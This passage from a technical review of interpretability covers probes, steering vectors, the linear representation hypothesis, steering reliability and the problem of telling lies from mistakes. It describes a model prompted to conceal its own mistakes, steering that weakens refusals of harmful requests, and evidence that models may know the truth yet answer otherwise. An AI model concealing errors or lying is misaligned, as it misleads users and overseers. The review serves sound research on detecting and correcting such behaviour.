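| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction | Changing the activation changes behaviour |
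| Termination | Projects the direction out | The model needs the direction for the task |
| Recovery | Removes the whole concept, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough by itself |

For utility, meaning how good a situation is for the people in it, they ran all of these tests except recovery. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, with pairs of scenarios, one better than the other, as examples. For correlation, they used each direction to pick the better scenario in new pairs. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then counted how often a sentiment classifier rated the continuation with the direction added as more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured how far accuracy fell.

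Logistic regression found the direction that best predicted utility, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. The direction from prompt difference predicted utility well and did change what the model wrote, but removing it barely lowered accuracy. Difference in means did best overall, and PCA and K-means also had clear effects in every experiment.

The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why a good predictor can be a poor steering vector. Honesty moved the activations by (2, 0), but logistic regression gave (1, 1), because the second entry helps to separate the classes even though honesty doesn't affect it. Adding (1, 1) to an activation therefore wastes part of the change on the second entry. When activations have thousands of entries, most of the change can be wasted in this way.

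The other two measurements also have weaknesses. A sentiment classifier can't distinguish a story in which things turn out better from one told more cheerfully, so the manipulation test may have measured tone rather than outcome. Removing a direction may not lower accuracy if other directions contain the same information, so the result for prompt difference doesn't prove that the model ignores that direction.

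### Whether a probe found the concept or learned it

Flexible probes create a further problem for correlation tests. If activations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from them, including tasks unrelated to anything the model has learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

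| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was very slightly better at the real task, but it was also so good at memorising that we can learn little about ELMo from its score. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The researchers suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help with both tasks.

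A weakness of this method is that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe's own ability to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. A low control score can therefore mean that the probe has limited ability to learn or that the activations make words hard to tell apart. For this reason, selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

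For a single direction tested on new sentences, a shortcut is a more common danger than memorised words. A shortcut is a property that happens to accompany the concept in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels that could be predicted only from the success rate at each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must have used information besides position.

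*Excess Separability* (2026), which studies probes for whether a model was trained on test questions, adds another control. It compares the probe with the best classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. One could test a truthfulness direction the same way. If a classifier that uses only the wording does equally well, the direction's score is no evidence that the model assesses truth.

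Even a probe that passes these controls may have found something the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments on models trained for a task where a certain linguistic property didn't help. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

### Rival labels

A direction can also be real and useful but have the wrong name. Zou and colleagues built an immorality detector for an uncensored version of Vicuna-33B. It responded when the model considered threatening children with a firearm, but also to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers suspect that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour and caution that the detector may not track intent, if the model has any.

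At least three labels fit this detector: immoral intent, immoral acts as a topic, and words that often appear near immoral acts. All three predict high scores on typical immoral examples and low scores on typical harmless ones, so more examples of the same kind can't settle which is right. Telling them apart requires examples on which they predict different scores. For instance, the word-based label predicts a high score for a police officer handing in a gun, although nothing immoral happens, and a low score for a politely worded fraud.

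Sometimes a closely related label fits much better than the one first tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They might have concluded from the first result alone that the model represented colour weakly or in some complicated way.

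A label can also cover two things that the model represents separately. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. An auditor who finds a "risk-taking" direction from questionnaires may therefore learn little about how much risk the model will take.

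### What a change in behaviour adds

Unlike a probe, steering can provide evidence of causation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard view that if moving activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the representation causally influences the behaviour. But the representation may not influence the behaviour in the way its label implies.

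Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, they found directions that detected a concept well but suppressed it when added, such as one for myopia, or short-sighted choices, in Olmo 3 7B. They required the reversed effect to be fairly steady across strengths, so an unlucky choice of strength doesn't explain it. Adding the direction also shifted activations in later heads that detected the concept, as if the concept were absent. When the researchers used this shift to decide which directions to reverse, an established steering method improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

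A thermostat's "too hot" signal behaves the same way, in that it accurately indicates heat but forcing it on cools the room. We don't know whether these attention heads work like thermostats, and Torop and colleagues treat the shift in later heads as a symptom of the reversal, not an explanation. Still, "detects myopia" and "promotes myopia" are separate claims, even when the direction has a causal effect.

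Steering can have the expected effect for an unexpected reason. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a fixed vector designed to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the vector gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already leaned towards, right or wrong. A better label for the vector might therefore be "already likely" than "correct". Testing it only on questions the model usually gets right would not reveal the difference.

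In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested labels on a larger scale by comparing steering vectors with features from sparse autoencoders. If a vector encodes a concept, the feature with the same label should be prominent in the vector's decomposition. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that both methods find the same objects, but either method could be at fault. The sparse autoencoder may have split a concept among several features, or the label may be attached to the wrong feature.

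### The linear representation hypothesis

Calling something "the honesty direction" assumes that honesty has a direction. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assumed the hypothesis to justify a method.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, draws on a more exact statement by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It contains two claims, which one can write together as

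$$a \approx a_0 + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $a_0$ is a baseline, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions for two concepts, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how strongly each concept is present. The first claim, composition as addition, is that a model represents two concepts together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a stronger or more certain concept has the same direction but a larger $s$.

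The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, is hard to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that it wasn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should specify a model, a layer, a concept and a set of texts $D$. Let $y(x)$ be the correct label for text $x$. The concept is linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

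$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(W a(x) + b,\; y(x))\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error one will accept. This covers only whether the information is there. To claim that the model uses it, one must also specify a change to the activation and find the corresponding change in the output.

The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions holds for some concepts but not others. Researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective in several models. But some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so no single direction means "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. In two models, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but researchers didn't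 find a linear form for the relation between a company and its chief executive. One suggested reason is that a relation becomes linear only if the two names in a pair appear together often in the training text.

The main theoretical results don't help much either, because they concern the last layer, where the model's final step is linear. Probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

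### One direction, four behaviours

Hewitt tested both of Olah's claims with steering vectors learned by gradient descent. Training made the desired responses more likely and penalised other changes to the model's predictions. In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction $v$ and four strengths. Adding $v$ at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. If the scale of a vector set the intensity of a concept, adding $v$ at a greater strength should have produced more of the same behaviour.

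In the second experiment, adding $v_1$ steered the model towards one task and adding $v_2$ steered it towards another, but adding $v_1 + v_2$ steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

A network can do this because, as described earlier, many neurons have a gate that stays almost closed until the activation points far enough along some direction. A longer push can open gates that a shorter one leaves closed, and the neurons behind them can cancel the earlier effect and start a new one. Surprisingly, training can arrange this very precisely in ordinary language models.

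One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. They were optimized by gradient descent to have bizarre effects, so they may reveal nothing about the directions that the model itself uses. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider other steering vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and learned vectors steer better while damaging text quality less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

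The point about quality is less convincing than the rest of the reply, because a vector can steer well without being natural. One could define a natural intervention as one that produces activations like those the model computes on ordinary text. A difference in means arguably fits this definition at strength one, since it moves the average of one class exactly onto the average of the other. But researchers often steer at strength five, where this argument doesn't apply. It is an open question whether Hewitt's experiments would still work if interventions had to be natural in this sense.

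Hewitt doesn't deny that some directions behave linearly in some contexts, but advises against relying on it. Even if adding a vector labelled "honesty" at strength 2 makes a model more honest, researchers still have to test whether strength 4 makes it more honest still, and whether adding a politeness vector as well makes it both honest and polite.

### Whether other directions would do as well

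The last step of the usual argument treats the direction as *the* representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors steer a model in the same way, so behaviour can't reveal which of them represents the concept. Their proof uses a Jacobian $J$, which here records how sensitive the model's score for each possible next token is to each entry of the activation. For small changes, adding $cv$ to the activation changes the scores by about $cJv$. Suppose that some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

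$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

The vectors with no effect form the null space of $J$. For example, if a toy model's output doesn't depend on the third entry of its activations, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer it identically.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but the sensitivities change between prompts, and so can the null space. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two entries for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt has nonzero vectors with no effect, but only the zero vector has no effect on both. Something similar happens in Llama and Qwen models, which rescale the final activation to a standard length, so stretching it leaves the output unchanged. The direction that has no effect in the last layer is therefore the prompt's own final activation, which differs for each prompt.

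Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that they need a null space shared by all prompts, but they assume it exists. They measured how much activations vary over 200 prompts. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and those of Qwen2.5-3B along 116 to 139 of 2,048. However, a direction along which activations vary little may still have a large effect when someone pushes along it. And if the researchers took one activation from each prompt, they could have found variation along at most 199 dimensions in any model.

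To test the idea directly, they also built a steering vector from 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and measured whether the trait scores changed. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which they consider negligible.

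This result would mean more if we knew how far the original vectors had moved the scores, but the effect sizes only compare steered versions with each other, not with the unsteered model. If a vector barely changes a model's politeness, adding a short random vector to that vector will barely change politeness either. One of the paper's results makes such weak steering a serious possibility. For sentiment in Llama, the difference in means and the PCA direction produced similar scores even though they pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. The two vectors could share a component that accounts for all of their effect, but a simpler explanation is that neither changed the scores much.

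The added vectors weren't always harmless. In a separate test on ordinary prompts, they changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise widens the spread of the scores, which should normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

The raw scores for the next token are even harder to reconcile with a large null space. In this test, the added vector was as long as the steering vector. For Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and the added vector moved them by another 41 to 118. The researchers emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more, but this is to be expected, because replacing a vector means removing one and adding another. The change from adding a vector was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large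 as the change from replacing one. By Pythagoras's theorem, a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, even with no null space.

Even if a shared null space exists, the original direction would still be meaningful. In the toy model, the whole effect of (1, 0, 5) comes from the 1, which every vector with the same effect shares. But the ambiguity undermines any argument based on the angle between two vectors, since (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0) have identical effects but a cosine similarity of only 0.2. The persona vectors from early in pretraining, which worked despite their low similarity to the final ones, may have shared more of the effective part than that similarity suggests.

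*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Someone who ignores components with no effect would count (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) as one representation. That seems reasonable for steering but may not be for reading, because the two vectors give different scores whenever the third entry varies.

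A termination test can also distinguish between vectors that steer identically. Projecting (1, 0, 0) out of the activation (1, 0, 0) leaves nothing. Projecting out (1, 0, 5) instead leaves about (0.96, 0, −0.19), which keeps nearly all of the part that affects the model's output, so the output hardly changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that successful steering alone doesn't identify a unique vector, but they go too far in extending this conclusion to every method that checks representations only through a model's output, because a termination test is such a method.

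### Which label the evidence supports

How much we can claim about a direction depends on which of these tests it has passed. The table uses an immorality direction as an example.

| Evidence | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| It separates new examples from the same dataset | A classifier for this dataset |
| It also works on other datasets and beats a classifier that sees only the wording | A direction from which one can read immorality, or something closely tied to it |
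| Adding and subtracting it have opposite effects over a range of strengths, larger than those of random vectors of the same length | A steering vector for immoral behaviour |
| Removing it weakens the behaviour, and restoring it brings the behaviour back | A component that the model uses to produce this behaviour in the situations tested |
| It passes all of these tests, stays low on "use the gun" in harmless text and rises for a politely worded fraud | The model's representation of immorality, at this layer and for these kinds of text |

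Some uses don't require the strongest label. An alarm can rely on a direction that the model doesn't use, but a rejected job applicant needs evidence that the model used the direction and that the direction is correctly named. Karvonen and Marks have fairly good evidence that the models used their race direction. It is less certain that "race" is the right name, since the cues a model associates with race may also indicate class or region. One could check this by measuring how much the direction responds to CVs that differ in class or region but not in race.

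## How reliably steering works

Karvonen and Marks could use steering as evidence about race because their intervention did roughly what they expected. Steering is often less dependable, and it can be dependable in some respects but not others. Its average effect is how much it changes the intended behaviour over many inputs. Its consistency is how similar the effect is across inputs. Its side effects are changes in anything else, such as fluency or arithmetic. Transfer is how much of the effect remains in a setting unlike the one the vector came from, such as another language.

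A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. Suppose a vector for honesty raises the score of the honest answer by 2 on two-thirds of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is $\frac{2}{3} \times 2 - \frac{1}{3} \times 1 = 1$, yet the vector makes an honest answer less likely on a third of the questions.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

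Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs instead. They tested two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each set, they took the mean activation at the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the mean activation at the other answer. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations is called contrastive activation addition, and most studies of reliability use this method.

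They measured a model's inclination towards the trait as

$$m = z_+ - z_-$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers before it converts them to probabilities. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average $m$. The slope of this line is what they call steerability. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of the vector raises $m$ by 2, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

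The slope varied widely between inputs in every set, and in several sets it was negative for almost half the inputs. A negative slope may not change the model's answer, for example if $m$ only falls from 5 to 4. But we can't assume that the vector will push a particular input in the intended direction.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. In one set about corrigibility, the model was easier to steer towards the trait when the matching answer was labelled B, and in one about self-awareness, when it was labelled A. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Sets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions about it, than on the model.

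### Predicting failure from the training activations

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. They used the same Llama model and 36 sets of questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs overall, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual sets.

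Two features predicted which sets would go well. One was agreement. Each contrast pair gives its own difference vector, and steering worked better when these pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. The other was separation along the steering direction, which they measured as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of the two classes along the direction and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, honest activations scored 6 and 4 and dishonest ones 2 and 0. The averages are 5 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, so $d' = 4$. If the scores had been much more spread out, the classes would have overlapped and $d'$ would have been lower.

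Braun's master's thesis, published in February 2026, describes the same experiments in more detail, so it is not an independent replication. Braun argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours, because the change needed to turn one answer into the other differs from input to input. If so, better training data would not help much. Consistent with this, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the difference vectors agree much more closely but did not make steering clearly more reliable.

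That result also makes agreement among the pairs' differences less useful as a warning sign. Pairs that share an instruction will have similar differences partly because of the instruction's wording, regardless of how the model represents the behaviour. Agreement is therefore most informative for comparing behaviours whose training prompts have the same form.

In the thesis, trained classifiers also separated the two classes completely, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents such behaviours clearly but in a way that steering can't use, because the classifiers had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and could have separated almost any labelling.

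The basic pattern holds in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. The paper's best predictor of steerability was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. It correlated at 0.76 with steerability on held-out questions, and at 0.74 after adjusting for differences between layers or between sets.

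Some of this correlation may arise because a longer vector both raises the ratio and pushes the model further for each unit of strength. This objection applies less to Braun's results on opposite effects, since making a vector longer doesn't usually reverse its effect. Either measure takes little compute and can be calculated before steering. A low value is a good reason to expect unreliable steering, but a high value is weaker evidence that steering will work, because even a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

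### Comparison with prompting

Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour can also just ask. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. It rates each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the user's instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and combines the ratings as

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $O = 0$ if any rating is zero. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the question gets nothing. Herbster and colleagues cite the benchmark among evidence that prompting and fine-tuning work better than steering. Some newer steering methods have since overtaken prompting on this score.

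Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues introduced SteerScope, which also measures knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. They tested 19 steering methods, two prompts and two fine-tuning methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Several steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompts, but each of these had larger average side effects than that prompt.

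The table shows some of the smaller model's results, as changes from its unsteered behaviour on the 0-to-2 scale. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
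| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned steering at every layer, with a strength that varies by token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Difference in means, which many of the transparency experiments described so far rely on, had a weak effect and reduced relevance almost as much as it strengthened the concept. In other languages its effect was about as strong, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. Most of the other steering methods showed the same pattern, so they would have seemed to transfer well to anyone who checked only whether the concept still appeared. Among the prompts, the fixed one did clearly worse than the one another model had written for the concept.

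SteerScope's results may not generalise far. The Gemma-2 models date from 2024 and are small. The concepts come from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, and a broad trait such as honesty may behave differently. The methods that act at a single layer all used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied four other models and found that steering worked best between 35% and 52% of the way through three of them, and between 63% and 70% in the fourth. Layer 20 may therefore have been a poor choice for some methods, but that can't explain the whole result, because the strongest method in the table acts at every layer and still had larger side effects than the prompt.

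Prompting is also not always an alternative to steering, because the prompt can be what makes the model dishonest. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to conceal its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. Its honesty score rose to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, and its writing stayed coherent. Over longer conversations, adding the same vector to every token made the model repeat itself a great deal, while their two methods that steer only some tokens caused much less repetition.

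### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. For each of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to spotting harmful intent, they computed a difference-in-means vector in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Around 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and a separate language model rated the answers for all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

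Steering one behaviour significantly changed between a third and a half of the others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or terser. These ratings came from a language model. A second model's ratings largely matched them, and human raters confirmed the ordering for four of fifteen main behaviours. Steering towards harmless traits can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

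Similarity between steering vectors, the usual quick check for side effects, explained at most 23% of the variation in those effects. Steering towards conciseness may therefore change expertise even if the two vectors are nearly at right angles. One reason is that a pair of vectors has a single similarity score, while steering towards each behaviour can affect the other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

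Ong and colleagues therefore represent the two behaviours differently. For the behaviour they steer, they use its steering vector $v_i$. For the behaviour that might change, they use a probe $r_j$ that detects it at a later layer. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the layer where they steer. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

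A small example shows how this allows opposite signs. Let $W$ leave vectors unchanged, and let behaviours A and B have steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and probes (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each vector scores 1 on its own probe, so both work as intended. Steering A has a forecast effect of $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 1$ on B, and steering B has a forecast effect of $0 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = -1$ on A. The usual check would have predicted no side effects, because the two steering vectors are at right angles.

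The method needs only ordinary text from the unsteered model. For the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size, and knowing only which behaviours are easily disturbed gave better predictions. A developer could use the method to decide what to test first, but it gets at least one sign in five wrong, which is too many for it to replace the tests.

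### Steering within a fixed loss of ability

Raj measured how strongly one can steer a model while keeping the damage within a limit set in advance. The study covers seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steered in both directions, which makes 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj considered only strengths that were very unlikely to have lowered accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and chose the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. Raj then tested that strength on new questions.

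On average, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and by 12.4 on new ones. The limits on damage held up less well on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 24 of the 56 combinations allowed any steering, and only 9 of those stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. Some failures at the 1-point limit probably reflect noise, since confirming that a loss is below one point takes many questions.

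The 3-point limit did not apply to abilities outside the three tests. At that limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The claim that steering "preserves capabilities" is therefore of little use without naming which ones.

### New prompts and free text

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors transfer to new prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts tended to work with the new ones, though usually less well. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

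Steering vectors that work on new multiple-choice questions can still fail on free text, so investigators who care about free text need to test it directly. Raj had another model rate free-text answers for sycophancy from 0 to 4. Steering moved the average rating as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering against sycophancy and 2.77 when steering towards it. For hallucination, however, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. The same hallucination vectors had moved answers the right way in 7 of 8 tests on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

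### Steering as an experiment

Steering needs to be more reliable for controlling a model than for making it transparent. An operator who steers a chatbot towards honesty needs the steering to work in nearly every conversation, but an investigator testing whether a model's honesty depends on some representation can learn a lot from the average effect.

In the example at the start of this section, the effect is +2 on two-thirds of questions and −1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Over 100 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.14, so the investigator can be confident that the average effect of 1 is real. The repeated tests have to use different inputs, because rerunning one question many times only averages out the randomness in how the model picks its words. If the vector pushes that question the wrong way, it will do so on every run.

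The investigator should also test the vector at several strengths, both adding and subtracting it. An effect that grows with strength and reverses when the vector is subtracted is much better evidence than a change at a single strength, particularly since Hewitt found vectors that produce a different behaviour at higher strengths. The strengths should stay within the range where the model still writes coherently, because incoherent text can score high or low on almost any measure.

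Even a clear effect that depends on the steering strength could come from disturbing the model in a general way. To test for this, researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors at the same layer and on the same inputs, and check whether the real vector has a larger effect than nearly all of them. The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to give the random vectors the same length as the real one, but models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead adjusts each vector's strength until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

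A vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had a larger effect than any of 320 random vectors. But the random vectors' average effect was 26.5% of the real vector's, so comparing the real vector only with no steering would have overstated how much of its effect was due to the concept.

Beating random vectors is also a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the real steering vector. The test therefore shows only that the real vector does better than unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues found that vectors loosely aligned with the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, had 73% of its effect, so many different vectors would have passed the same test.

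A stricter control keeps the training examples but randomly swaps the two members of each contrast pair before averaging their differences. The swaps are meant to remove the concept and keep everything else, but they can leave much of the concept in place. If every pair differed by (2, 0), random swaps would turn some of the differences into (−2, 0), and the average would still lie along the original line unless they cancelled exactly. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four were closely aligned with it.

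Raj used similar controls, and their average effect was close to zero, but such an average is likely even if individual control vectors have large effects. A shuffled vector is as likely to point towards the concept as away from it, so the effects tend to cancel. Raj also averaged over steering in both directions, so a general disturbance that always raised the score would count as a success in one direction and a failure in the other. The spread of the control vectors' effects is therefore more informative than their average.

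None of these precautions helps with a single decision, such as one refused loan, because the vector may push that input the wrong way.

These checks also fail when a side effect of steering influences the outcome the investigator is measuring. Suppose steering a model to represent less risk makes it approve more loans, but also makes its answers terser, and terse answers contain fewer objections. The effect would be repeatable, grow with steering strength and exceed that of random vectors, which don't tend to make answers terse. To rule this out, the investigator would have to steer for terseness directly and compare the results.

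Luo and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their sycophancy vectors, writing pairs of prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact in one and right about it in the other. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors. The results differed when people rated free-text answers. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct wrong users more often without contradicting right ones more, while Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement.

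Repetition and comparison with random vectors protect only against false positives. If steering changes nothing, the model may not use the representation, or the vector may be a bad one. Before drawing a conclusion from such a result, an investigator should show that the same vector, at the same strength and on similar inputs, changes another behaviour known to depend on the concept.

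## Telling dishonesty from error

Several of the steering experiments above tried to make models more honest. To judge whether they succeeded, we have to tell lies from mistakes, which can look identical in a model's text. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often name deception as a problem that work on models' internals should solve, and that some think only such work can solve it.

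Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids asserting what is false, while an honest model asserts what it believes. Suppose a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, it is dishonest, even though the answer is correct. A perfect detector of false statements would flag "Sydney" and pass "Canberra", and a perfect lie detector would do the opposite.

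Lying here means stating something one believes to be false. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A model could do that using only true statements.

### Whether wrong answers were lies

On TruthfulQA, reading a truthfulness direction picked the right answer far more often than standard scoring did. Zou and colleagues inferred that the models mostly knew the truth but gave a different answer, which would make them dishonest. The largest model also did no better than the smallest under standard scoring, although larger models rated the truth of answers much more accurately. The researchers argued that both scores should have risen if honesty stayed constant with size, so larger models may be less honest.

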